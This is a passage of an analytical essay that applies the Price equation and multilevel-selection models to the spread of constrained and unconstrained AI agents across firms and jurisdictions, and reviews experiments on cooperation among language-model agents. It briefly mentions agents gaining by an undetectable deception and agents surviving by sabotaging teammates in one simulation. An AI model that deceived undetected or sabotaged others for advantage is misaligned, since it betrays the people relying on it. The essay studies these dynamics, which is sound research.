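| 1 | 77.6% | 16.3% | 60.9% | 0.36 | 53.6% |
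| 2 | 75.0% | 13.0% | 71.3% | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 10.2% | 80.0% | 0.25 | 59.7% |
| 4 | 68.9% | 7.8% | 86.8% | 0.18 | 60.8% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 5.9% | 91.5% | 0.12 | 60.4% |
| 9 | 49.3% | 1.8% | 98.6% | 0.01 | 48.6% |

The overall share peaks near 61% after four periods, when F has fallen below the critical value of 0.2. By the ninth period the share is lower than at the start. F falls even though the jurisdictions still differ by about 61 points after four periods, because A has outgrown B so far that few agents are left in B and A's share of all agents has little room to grow. Meanwhile, unconstrained agents keep spreading inside A, which now contains almost all agents.

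The steady rise over the first three or four periods could continue only if something renewed the differences between groups, as reseeding cultures from a few cells did for Chuang's bacteria. Without that renewal, an analyst who extrapolated from those periods would be wrong. The differences could be renewed if new jurisdictions adopted different rules, or if constrained agents moved to places where others are constrained. The long-run threshold then depends on b, c and how fast the differences reappear.

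### F as relatedness

Under the assumptions above, the rule bF > c is equivalent to Hamilton's rule for kin selection, rb > c, where r is relatedness, c is the cost of helping to the helper, and b is the benefit to the recipient. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) defines r as the between-group variance divided by the total variance, which is F, and treats it as the weight of selection between groups. Selection within groups has the weight 1 − r. In the example, selection between groups has a strength of b − c = 0.8 and a weight of 0.36, which multiply to 0.288. Selection within groups has a strength of 0.2 and a weight of 0.64, which multiply to 0.128. Multiplying each product by the total variance of 0.25 gives the 0.072 and 0.032 found earlier.

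Gardner explains that multilevel selection and kin selection divide the same covariance in different ways. Multilevel selection divides it by group, while kin selection divides it by cause, using a regression that estimates how an agent's fitness depends on its own trait and on the trait of those around it. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* fits this regression with one coefficient for the agent's own trait (−c) and one for its partners' average trait (b), then puts the fitted equation into the selection term of the Price equation. The result is (−c + rb) times the trait's variance, where r measures how strongly an agent's trait is associated with its partners'.

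Relatedness in this sense doesn't require common ancestry. Agents in one jurisdiction may resemble each other because developers built them on the same base model or because a regulator forced the same rules on unrelated models, and F is the same in both cases. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, accepts either reserving the word "kinship" for genes or extending it to ideas that people inherited from the same source. He would not extend it to people who merely seek out others with similar ideas. The definition of kinship doesn't change the calculation, but the source of the resemblance affects how long it lasts, since a regulator can quickly repeal a rule.

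The two accounts also credit the benefit to different agents. The multilevel account credits a successor to the agent that produced it, while the kin account credits it to the agent whose restraint made it possible. An analyst has to use one method throughout. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, warn that crediting an individual with both the help it gives and the help it receives overstates the advantage of helping.

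Biologists disagree less about whether the two methods are equivalent than about what the equivalence implies. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group selection models, 68 of which discussed the equivalence. Researchers accepted it without qualification in 12 of those studies, rejected it in three, and in 53 said that it depended on the case or did not extend to explanation. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the preference for a qualified answer is clear.

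### The data an analyst needs

A full split requires the following:

- **Membership.** The analyst must know which group each agent belonged to at the start of the period. Successors count towards the group they came from, even if a firm has since moved them to another country.
- **The trait.** The same test of whether an agent is constrained has to apply in both periods, or a change of test will look like a change in the population.
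- **Successors.** Each agent needs a count of successors in whichever unit the analyst has chosen, such as copies or computing power.
- **Descent.** Each later agent needs a predecessor. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* does this for songs by linking people to those who influenced them, and an analyst could link imitators to the firms they copied in the same way. Frank allows several ancestors to share a descendant, so a merged model can count half towards each of its two parents.
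- **Newcomers.** Agents with no predecessor need a separate term. If 20 unconstrained agents of an entirely new kind appeared in the example, the constrained share would end at 49.2% instead of 53.6%, with no change in selection.

Descent is likely to be the hardest of these to establish, because firms rarely disclose which firms they imitated. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* argues that the Price equation's assumptions about who descends from whom limit its scope.

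Group totals are enough to calculate part of the split. Suppose an analyst knows only that A grew from 100 agents to 134 while its constrained share fell from 80% to 77.6%, and that B shrank to 86 while its share fell from 20% to 16.3%. If no agents moved between groups or arrived from outside, these figures give a between-group term of +0.072 and a total of −0.032 for all changes within the groups. The analyst can't tell from them whether unconstrained agents outcompeted the others or developers relaxed the rules of agents they already had. Published market shares will usually support only this partial split.

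### Groups that differ only in their members

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two populations and any record of descent, so it can't show what caused a change or what will happen next. Calculating the table of later periods, for instance, required the fitness formula as an extra assumption. Frank and Gardner both accept these limits. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes work that uses formal counterfactual methods to interpret the equation causally, but the causal assumptions have to come from outside the equation.

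*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to the rules of online communities and describes the equation's two terms as selective and stochastic forces. For AI agents, calling the transmission term stochastic would often be misleading, because a firm that relaxes its rules to match a competitor does so deliberately.

The between-group term is the easiest to misread, because it can be positive even when the jurisdiction has no effect on any agent's fitness. Suppose that customers prefer constrained agents wherever they are, so that fitness is 1 for an unconstrained agent and 1.2 for a constrained one. A still grows faster than B because it has a larger share of constrained agents, and the between-group covariance is +0.018 out of a total of +0.050. An analyst might credit A's government with more than a third of the gain,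 although the same agents would have done equally well in B.

The remedy is contextual analysis, a regression of each agent's fitness on its own trait and its group's average trait. The group matters only if its average explains some of an agent's fitness beyond what the agent's own trait explains. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses this method for male animals in separate pools, regressing each male's fitness on his own aggression and his pool's average aggression, because a simple Price split might make a by-product of individual selection look like group selection. If customers simply prefer constrained agents, the group coefficient is zero. In the original example, the group coefficient is 1, which equals b, and the coefficient on the agent's own constraint is −0.2, which equals −c.

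Contextual analysis also has a weakness, because it can find a group effect when groups have the same average fitness. Suppose that each jurisdiction has a fixed supply of chips, so that neither can outgrow the other, and that fitness is 1 + 0.2p − 0.2z. Average fitness is then 1 in both A and B, and the between-group covariance is zero. The regression still gives a group effect of 0.2, because an agent in A faces weaker competitors than an agent in B. Gardner argues, for a related reason, that contextual analysis does not measure group selection in the traditional sense, since it tracks the fitness of individuals rather than groups. Frank sees no conflict between contextual analysis and the Price equation, because the regression can be used within the equation as a more detailed account of fitness.

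It is sensible to use both methods, because the Price split shows whether some groups outgrew others, and the regression helps to show whether belonging to those groups made a difference. With only two jurisdictions, however, neither result is very informative. If A also had cheaper electricity, the regression would attribute the effect of electricity to restraint, and correcting this would require more jurisdictions with other combinations of restraint and electricity prices.

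### Van Veelen's criticism and the replies

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has criticised the use of the Price equation since 2005. In 2012 he and three colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the remark is very helpful to a child who does not know the aim of football. He argues that the equation defines selection, and that nobody should expect a definition to make predictions.

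Van Veelen's more serious objection is to b and c. The regression that produces them assumes that fitness changes linearly as the trait becomes more common. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that a Price-like equation holds exactly for any regression of fitness that includes a constant and a linear effect of the trait, whether or not the regression describes the real process. He tested this on an artificial population in which fitness rose with the square of the trait and the true linear effect was zero. A linear regression estimated that effect at 0.984, and the equation still balanced.

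The same problem arises when the benefits of restraint depend on a threshold. Suppose that foreign customers trust a jurisdiction only if at least 70% of its agents are constrained, and that trust adds 0.6 to the fitness of every agent there. If baseline fitness is 0.9 and constraint costs 0.2, every agent in A and B has the same fitness in the first period as in the original example. An analyst would again estimate b as 1. But A's constrained share drops below 70% after four periods, and the benefit then disappears at once. If the shares had started at 60% and 40%, neither jurisdiction would have received the benefit.

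Van Veelen's solution is to add terms to the rule until it matches the way fitness really works. If two partners gain an extra benefit d only when both are constrained, perhaps because they can then safely share confidential data, the rule becomes

rb + [(1 − r)z̄ + r]d > c.

The term in brackets is the chance that a constrained agent's partner is also constrained. If r is 0.36 and half the population is constrained, this chance is 0.68. It rises with z̄, so a constraint of this kind may fail while it is rare and spread once it is common. The simple rule cannot represent this because it treats b as fixed.

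Defenders of the equation accept the example but dispute its importance. Gardner points out that the fitted slope times the variance gives the correct amount of selection however badly the line fits. Frank argues that any method gives the same predictions from the same assumptions, so the fault lies in the assumptions, not the equation. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's rule, welcomes the rule's realism but notes that it does not predict the outcome of selection either.

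Van Veelen agrees that the simple rule gets the direction of selection right if b and c come from a regression on the same data, but he denies that they then measure benefit and cost. An analyst of AI agents can therefore safely report the between-group and within-group terms of a past change, but needs to check any forecast made from b and c. Van Veelen's check is whether the coefficients stay the same when the make-up of the population changes, as they do if the regression has the right form. An analyst who estimates b as 1 when the shares are 80% and 20% should estimate it again after the shares shift, and distrust the forecast if b has changed by more than chance would explain.

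## Working out when selection between groups wins

In jurisdictions A and B, bF > c held for four periods and then failed, because the group separation F had fallen too low and nothing restored it. In models of the long run, selection between groups is more likely to win when there are many groups, there is little copying between them, and they replace one another quickly.

### Groups that grow and split

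In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which selection between groups arises from the reproduction of individual members. The population has m groups with at most n members each. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a fellow member a benefit b, and a defector does neither, so the two types correspond to constrained and unconstrained agents. The model repeats three steps:

1. One member of the whole population reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group.
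2. If this takes the group over its maximum size, a random member of the group usually dies.
3. Occasionally the full group splits in two instead, with its members divided at random, and another group, picked at random, disappears.

Groups of cooperators have more offspring, so they split more often. Traulsen and Nowak assumed that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly and that groups rarely split, so one type has time to take over a group completely before it splits.

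A lone cooperator's descendants must therefore win twice. To fill their own group they need n − 1 net gains. At each one they have a handicap of c, plus b/(n − 1) because a cooperator cannot help itself. To spread from one group to all m, they need m − 1 further net gains, each with an advantage of b − c. Selection favours cooperation if the total advantage exceeds the total handicap:

(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

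For more than two groups, this rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When m is large, the right-hand side is close to 1 + n/m, which is the usual form of the rule.

With 50 groups of 10, the usual form requires a benefit of 1.2 times the cost, and the exact form 1.21. With 5 groups of 1,000, the usual form requires 201 times the cost and the exact form about 334, so the usual form is a poor approximation when there are few groups. With two groups, the exact condition cannot hold. If each agent also received its own share of the benefit, two groups would need b/c > n, or more than 1,000 for groups of 1,000.

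In this rule, "favours" means only that a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators. In a population of 500, both chances are close to 1 in 500, which is what luck alone would give.

### What carries over to a few developers or two great powers

The direction of the effects carries over. Restraint must bring a larger benefit to survive when groups are few and large, because selection then has many steps to act against it within each group and few to act between groups.

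The numbers do not carry over, partly because it is unclear what to count as n. A developer may run a million copies of one model and change them all in a single release. Those copies behave like one member of the group, so n should count the agent types that can gain or lose share separately. With five developers, the benefit would have to be 5 times the cost if each developer had a dozen types, and more than 300,000 times the cost if each had a million independent agents. If a developer imposes the same limits on every agent, selection inside the firm also cannot act against restraint until an unconstrained variant appears.

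The model also assumes that groups die at random, whereas investors abandon weak firms first. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) changed this assumption and found that the required ratio of benefit to cost fell substantially. States fit the model worst, because they almost never split and seldom disappear when they lose influence. The formula therefore can't give a reliable threshold for the United States and China.

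### Competition at both levels at once

Traulsen and Nowak's groups are nearly uniform by the time they split, but a firm's mix of agents can change while the firm competes. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, model both processes together for a very large number of large groups. Let f(t, p) be the density of groups with constrained share p at time t, and p̄ the average share. With a fixed benefit and cost, their equation becomes

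∂f/∂t = ∂/∂p [c p(1 − p) f] + λ(b − c)(p − p̄) f.

The first term pushes every group towards zero constraint, at a speed set by c. The second term expands groups that are more constrained than average and shrinks the others. λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition inside them.

Constrained agents survive in the long run only if λ exceeds a critical value,

λ* = θc/(b − c), or equivalently b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

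Here θ measures how scarce highly constrained groups are at the start. If groups' constrained shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, θ is 1 and one group in ten is more than 90% constrained. In a typical starting population with a θ of 2, only one in a hundred is.

The formula reflects a balance among the most constrained groups. Unconstrained agents spread even there, which thins out the groups near full constraint at a rate of θc. Those groups meanwhile outgrow the average group at a rate of λ(b − c)(1 − p̄). The two rates are equal when

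p̄ = 1 − λ*/λ.

Take b = 1 and c = 0.2, as in the jurisdictions example. If θ is 1, λ* is 0.25, so constrained agents die out when λ is 0.25 or less. When groups grow at the average rate of their members, λ is 1, and the constrained share settles at 75%. If θ is 2 and λ is still 1, it settles at 50%.

Jurisdictions A and B had the same b and c and also grew at their members' average rate, yet restraint was declining there by the fifth period. There were no groups with more restraint to replace them as they lost theirs. Cooney's model always has such groups, because it assumes infinitely many groups, some of which are still close to full constraint. It therefore overstates the prospects of restraint among a handful of developers.

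Even with that reserve, the advantage of being unconstrained limits what group competition can achieve, an effect Cooney and colleagues call the "shadow of lower-level selection". It matters most when a group does best with a mixture, as a firm might if some of its agents were free to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, simulated a case in which groups did best with 75% cooperators. As competition between groups grew stronger, the population approached 50% cooperators, the share at which a group does as well as one with only cooperators. The fully cooperative groups are the reserve from which the others come, and they can replenish the population only while they do better than average, so the average can't rise above their level.

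In Alexiou and Cooney's model, groups meet in pairs and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. This resembles rivalry between states more than steady growth does, although the model still assumes a great many groups. Their calculations and simulations suggest that, for θ = 1, the critical strength is the private cost divided by the difference between a fully constrained group's chances of winning and losing against a fully unconstrained one. With a private cost of 0.2 and a 60% chance of winning, the critical strength is 0.2/0.2 = 1. With a 55% chance it is 2, so a constraint that barely affects who wins needs very frequent contests to survive.

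### Many groups

With few groups, luck can outweigh a real advantage. Suppose half of m groups are fully constrained and half fully unconstrained, and a constrained group is 10% more likely to be the next to expand. Each expansion replaces a group picked at random. The chance that constrained groups eventually replace all the others is 1/(1 + 1.1^(−m/2)), which is 52% for two groups, 55% for four and 92% for 50. Even if a constrained group is three times as likely to expand, it has only a 75% chance of replacing a single rival.

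So the victory of one great power, or of one developer out of four, is weak evidence of whether its policy on restraint helped. An analyst would have to look for the mechanism directly, for example by asking customers who switched why they did.

The number of groups also matters less if constrained groups compete mainly with one another. Cooney and colleagues cite work by Akdeniz and van Veelen suggesting that competition confined to neighbouring groups makes cooperation harder to sustain. A successful group's neighbours tend to be its own offshoots, so when it expands again it displaces groups like itself. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* calls this a cancellation effect, which makes costly cooperation harder to evolve but not impossible. Developers of constrained agents face the same problem if they all compete for the same cautious customers, such as hospitals and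 banks, because they then take customers from one another and constrained agents' share of the market stays the same.

### Little copying between groups

Traulsen and Nowak extended their rule to include migration between groups. If z is the average number of migrants that leave a group during its lifetime, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + z + n/m.

With 50 groups of 10, one migrant per lifetime raises the threshold from 1.2 to 2.2, and five raise it to 6.2. One migrant can raise it this much because a single defector may take over a group of cooperators.

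A developer can copy a rival by imitating its features, hiring its engineers, starting from weights it has published, or training a model on the outputs of the rival's model (distillation). If such copying is indiscriminate, it makes firms more alike and lowers F. Suppose that in each period, copies of agents drawn at random from the whole population replace 10% of the agents in A and B. This shrinks the gap between A's and B's shares of constrained agents by 10% and F by 19%. Starting from 0.36, F falls below the critical value of 0.2 after three periods, even without any selection.

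The simulation in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* shows why a practice that benefits a group may need protection from outside influence. Each person tries to match the most skilled member of their group, with varying success. Using AI as a substitute for one's own work raises the average result but narrows the spread, so fewer people surpass the person they learn from. Using it as a complement keeps the spread wide, which lets the group's best performers improve faster. When whole populations adopted one use or the other, those using AI as a complement did better only after 18 generations. In a mixed population, people copy whoever is doing better now, so substitution can take over before complementary use shows its benefit.

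Complementary use needed slightly more isolation than the threshold of about 90% for learning inside the group suggests. The other 10% of encounters were with anyone in the population, including fellow members, so with three equal groups the true share was about 93%. At lower levels, complementary use sometimes rose by chance and then lost to the other use. It won in one run at 85%, but in that run both uses reduced learning errors equally, so complementary use probably put the individual at less of a disadvantage.

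The model concerns people's habits and, as the paper acknowledges, lacks strong empirical support, so its 90% figure is not a threshold for AI developers. Its more useful result is that three groups can be enough if their boundaries are strong. But strong boundaries only preserve differences that already exist, and the model's groups started out different: one had some early complementary users, one had some early substituters and one did not use AI.

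### Fast turnover of groups

Lewontin's objection to group selection was that groups die and reproduce too slowly. Whether this matters depends on how quickly a group loses its restraint. Suppose 99% of a firm's agents are constrained, and the unconstrained ones are 15% fitter. The constrained share falls to half after about 33 generations of agents. Competition between firms then has 33 years to act if the firm replaces its agents once a year, but less than eight months if the firm reassigns work each week to whichever agents did best.

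In Traulsen and Nowak's model, slow turnover does harm only when unconstrained agents keep arriving, because a long-lived group receives more of them. Without migration, a group that has become uniform stays uniform. A firm that takes in one outside type of agent a year has a z of about 1 if it lasts a year and about 10 if it lasts a decade. For 50 firms with 10 types each, this raises the threshold from 2.2 to 11.2. An analyst should therefore compare the lifetime of a group with both the lifetime of an agent and the rate at which unconstrained agents enter the group.

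When selection between groups is infrequent, greater strength can compensate. In the version of the model that Cooney and colleagues analyse, which has a limited number of groups, doubling the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them halves the amount by which b/c must exceed 1. A rare event that moves half the market to safer firms could therefore do as much as many small shifts, but only if the firms remain different from one another in the meantime.

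### Copying in place of death

Large developers seldom fail, and states almost never do, so selection between them has to work mainly through cultural group selection, which does not require the losing groups to disappear. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* lists three routes: some groups survive better, others copy the traits of successful groups, and people move to successful groups. Such movement does not have to make groups more alike, because newcomers may conform. For example, an engineer who joins a cautious developer may adopt its practices rather than keep those of a previous employer.

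Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the second route in 2002. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, they showed that imitation can spread a beneficial norm quickly from group to group. But the result depends on how the norm affects the individual. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, explain that the model assumes norms that are stable once common. They write the advantage of following such a norm as

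s(p − p̃),

where p is the share of the group that follows it, p̃ is a tipping point and s is positive. Below the tipping point followers do worse than others, and above it they do better. A trait that is costly at every level of p cannot spread in this model, because no group retains it.

Some constraints on AI agents could have a tipping point. One example is keeping a tamper-proof record of an agent's actions. This is only an expense when few trading partners ask for such records, but going without one becomes more expensive once most partners refuse to deal with agents that have none. Once a firm or country has copied the practice widely enough to pass the tipping point, selection within it spreads the practice to the rest of its agents. But an agent that forgoes a profitable deception nobody can detect is at a disadvantage however many others do the same, so a group that copies this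 restraint will start to lose it again.

Boyd and colleagues also simulated how copying affects the separation between groups, using 500 groups of 100 people, half of them following one norm and half another. Each person had a 2% chance of learning from an outsider. When people responded weakly to differences in payoff, F fell to about 0.2. When they responded strongly, it stayed near 0.8, because habits learned from outsiders brought low payoffs in each group and people soon dropped them. Adaptation inside groups therefore erodes a constraint that always puts its followers at a disadvantage, but protects one that benefits them when it is common.

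Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and others had argued that cultural transmission can make cooperation harder to evolve than gene-like inheritance does. In their main model, altruism was always costly, and in all their models adaptation was too weak to preserve differences between groups. Boyd and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that strong adaptation describes human societies better. For AI agents, an analyst can settle this case by case by checking whether constrained agents do better or worse than their neighbours where most agents are already constrained.

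If they do better, selection between groups can spread cooperation much more easily. In Alexiou and Cooney's model, any amount of competition between groups (any λ above zero) then eventually spreads cooperation everywhere, provided that some groups start above the tipping point and fully cooperative groups win most contests.

### Whether the constraint travels with the product

Copying helps restraint only if the imitator takes the constraint as well as the product. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, contrast two traits of fishing groups. Neighbours can see the antennas on a boat and imitate its use of radio. They cannot see good bookkeeping, which may spread only because groups without it fail. In AI, the product is usually as visible as the antennas, while many constraints are as hidden as the accounts. The effect of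 each route can be inferred from what it exposes to the imitator:

| Route | What the imitator gets | When the constraint is likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating features | What customers can see | When it only shows in rare or private situations |
| Hiring staff | Methods and know-how | When the new employer does not want it |
| Distillation | Behaviour on the sampled tasks | When few samples involve an action the original would refuse |
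| Open weights | The whole model | When the new user retrains the model to remove it |

Restraint can fare worse when rivals copy a firm's product without its constraint than when they copy nothing. Suppose a firm with constrained agents grows by 20% a year because its product is better, while a rival grows by 10%. The constraint lowers the first firm's growth by two percentage points. If the rival copies the product without the constraint, it will grow by 22% and overtake the first firm. The constrained firm keeps its lead only if the constraint itself attracts customers, for example by earning their trust, and the rival cannot win that trust by faking the constraint.

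Imitators may also misjudge what made a firm successful. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares copied traits to a virus, which can spread whether or not it benefits its host. Other firms could therefore copy a successful developer's useless rules and overlook its valuable ones.

The lobster fishers studied by Waring and Acheson show that restraint can spread between groups that rarely die. The fishers belong to "harbor gangs", typically of 8 to 50 boats, which defend their own waters, so a gang that leaves lobsters in the sea can catch them later. Members still gained by setting more traps than their neighbours, and proposals for a statewide limit failed for decades. In the 1970s four islands set their own limits. Island gangs were generally small and hard to join, and some admitted only people whose families owned land there. A 1995 law then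 divided the coast into seven zones, whose elected councils set their own trap limits. Rules restricting entry to the fishery spread to most zones.

The islands had small groups, strong boundaries and a benefit that stayed within the group, as the models require. The evidence that gangs copied one another is weaker. Waring and Acheson think it extremely likely that gangs learned territorial practices this way, but found no direct evidence. The later rules were easier to copy because they were public, and wardens checked that fishers obeyed them. A developer's internal limits on its agents are usually neither public nor checked by outsiders, so rivals who want to copy them may be unable to tell what the limits are or whether the developer follows them.

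## Testing the prediction on populations of language-model agents

Selection between groups may reward restraint that selection within groups punishes. If so, breeding from the best groups should produce different individuals from breeding from the best individuals. The geneticist William Muir found this in hens. Breeders had usually picked the hens that laid the most eggs, but a hen in a shared cage can lay more by bullying its cagemates, and its daughters inherit the aggression. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), Muir instead selected whole cages of related hens by how each cage performed. The annual death rate in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the fourth, and the hens laid far more eggs.

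Researchers have since run evolutionary experiments on agents built on language models, but few of these experiments compare the two kinds of selection as directly. Most use social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by not contributing, but everyone earns more if all contribute than if none do. A contributor resembles a constrained agent because it gives up a profit that a similar agent would take.

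### Selecting whole groups

*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, reports the closest counterpart to Muir's comparison. According to a summary in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), by Huynh, Pham and colleagues, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while group selection kept them prosocial. This is what multilevel selection theory predicts. A bias in how models rewrite prompts is unlikely to explain the difference, since it should affect both kinds of selection alike. But the direction of the result doesn't show how strong competition between real firms would have to be to produce the same effect.

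In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) selected among whole societies of agents, but did not run a comparable test of selection among individuals. In each society, six agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could survive by sabotaging the others. All agents in a society followed the same written rules. The researchers scored each society on output, survival and conflict, and a language model revised the rules, mostly starting from those of societies that had scored well.

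After 30 rounds of revision, the best rules scored 0.556 out of 1. Rules requiring agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules requiring them to attack opponents and hoard resources scored zero. The helpful agents had already avoided all conflict, so the improvement came from output, which rose from 30% to 91% of what the projects needed. The revised rules required agents to deposit materials as soon as they had them, and agents no longer spent most of their turns on messages.

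Every agent in a society had the same rules, so all the variation was between societies and the group separation F was 1. A rule therefore couldn't spread just by helping an agent beat its teammates. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test selection of individual agents, and their score penalised conflict directly.

*Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020) varied the balance between individual and group selection, using simulated agents much simpler than language models. An agent's reproductive success depended partly on its own earnings and partly on its group's average. When only its own earnings counted, cooperation emerged once the game multiplied contributions to the common pot by five. The more the group average counted, the smaller the multiplier needed for cooperation. A firm could create a similar shift by deciding which agents to keep based on team results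 rather than individual results.

### An early experiment with a single population

Cooperation can survive selection among individuals. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents ten units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount. No pair met twice, but donors saw what the recipient had recently given to someone else, so generosity could earn a good reputation. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models that were current in 2024.

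On average, only agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably richer over the generations, and they failed to do so in two of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in those two runs, compared with at least 50% in the three successful runs. Resources declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, while several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then crashed.

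The Price equation distinguishes two ways generosity could have risen. Generous agents may have survived more often (selection), or newcomers may have been more generous than the survivors they learned from (transmission). The best Claude run shows signs of both. Survivors were more generous than the discarded agents in six generations, and newcomers were often more generous than the survivors. With GPT-4o, newcomers were often less generous than the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two causes. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem in their arithmetic market by adding runs in which agents survived at random.

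This ranking did not hold for later models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models in repeated two-player games and found that GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same company as GPT-4o, was the most cooperative. Results also depend on the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas they play only once. Even GPT-4o did better in a different game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, though its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected. A model's behaviour in one game is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave, or how the same model will behave in another game.

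### Groups of four and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how group size affects the outcome. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write game strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and to turn each strategy into a program. They then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one model and one attitude.

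In every generation, the users' agents played in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared earnings with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. Occasionally a user switched at random. The researchers ran this 2,000-generation process 100 times for each game and group size.

The agents played three games:

- In the public goods game, the game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the group.
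- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that recovers only if they leave enough of it.

The table shows the averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total earnings, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
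|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains the better results in groups of four. If half of all users are Collective, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of containing only Collective agents. Such a group can earn so much that other users copy its members. For a random group of 64, the chance of being all Collective is about one in 18 billion billion.

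The rule bF > c limits this explanation. When groups of n agents form at random from a large population, F is 1/n, or 0.25 for groups of four and about 0.016 for groups of 64. In one round of the public goods game, the group benefit b is 2, because contributions double, and the private cost c is 1. For groups of four, bF is therefore 0.5, which is less than c. Agents that contributed in every round regardless of the others would become less common even in groups of four.

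Retaliation probably provides the rest of the help. The games last 20 rounds, and many Collective agents contribute only if enough others did so in the previous round. Suppose three of them are grouped with a Selfish agent and stop contributing after it gives nothing in the first round. The Selfish agent earns 2.5 units in that round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total, while a member of a fully contributing group earns 40. In a group of 64, the other members may not react to one Selfish agent. If they keep contributing, it earns about 59.

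In the collective-risk game, contributions beyond the required half add no benefit. Collective agents often contributed anyway, so a Selfish agent could take the benefit without putting it at risk. This explains why small groups preserved few Collective users in that game, although welfare was higher than in large groups.

Cooperation survived less well in the other two games than a 40% share suggests, because random switching alone would leave half the users Collective. Selection therefore still worked against Collective users. In the main simulation, a user copied a peer with the same earnings half the time, and even the largest possible gap in earnings raised that chance only to 73%. When the researchers raised the maximum to 98%, the Collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common-pool game.

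Selfish agents using Gemini had taken over 87% of the population, but welfare in the common-pool game still rose to 94% because, in groups of four, these agents harvested lightly enough to preserve the stock. Counting only the instructions given to agents would have suggested that restraint had collapsed. With groups of 64, strong selection left few Collective users in any game, and welfare in the common-pool game was 8%.

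Comparing only two group sizes also does not show what happens at sizes in between. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify or even reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

### One table of six agents or several

Huynh and colleagues examined a different kind of size, the number of agents outside the group. They ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma with five models. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys their remaining units with a known probability. Each player's fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

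Most of the models hardly responded to the size of the risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly 2 per round. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so all-Qwen groups almost never reached the target. Grok 4.20 kept paying after its groups had already reached it.

The researchers used the earnings from these games to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single table, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its tablemates. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the models that selection favoured met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 with random seating, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of just seven or eight. At 10% risk, selection favoured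 Qwen in both populations.

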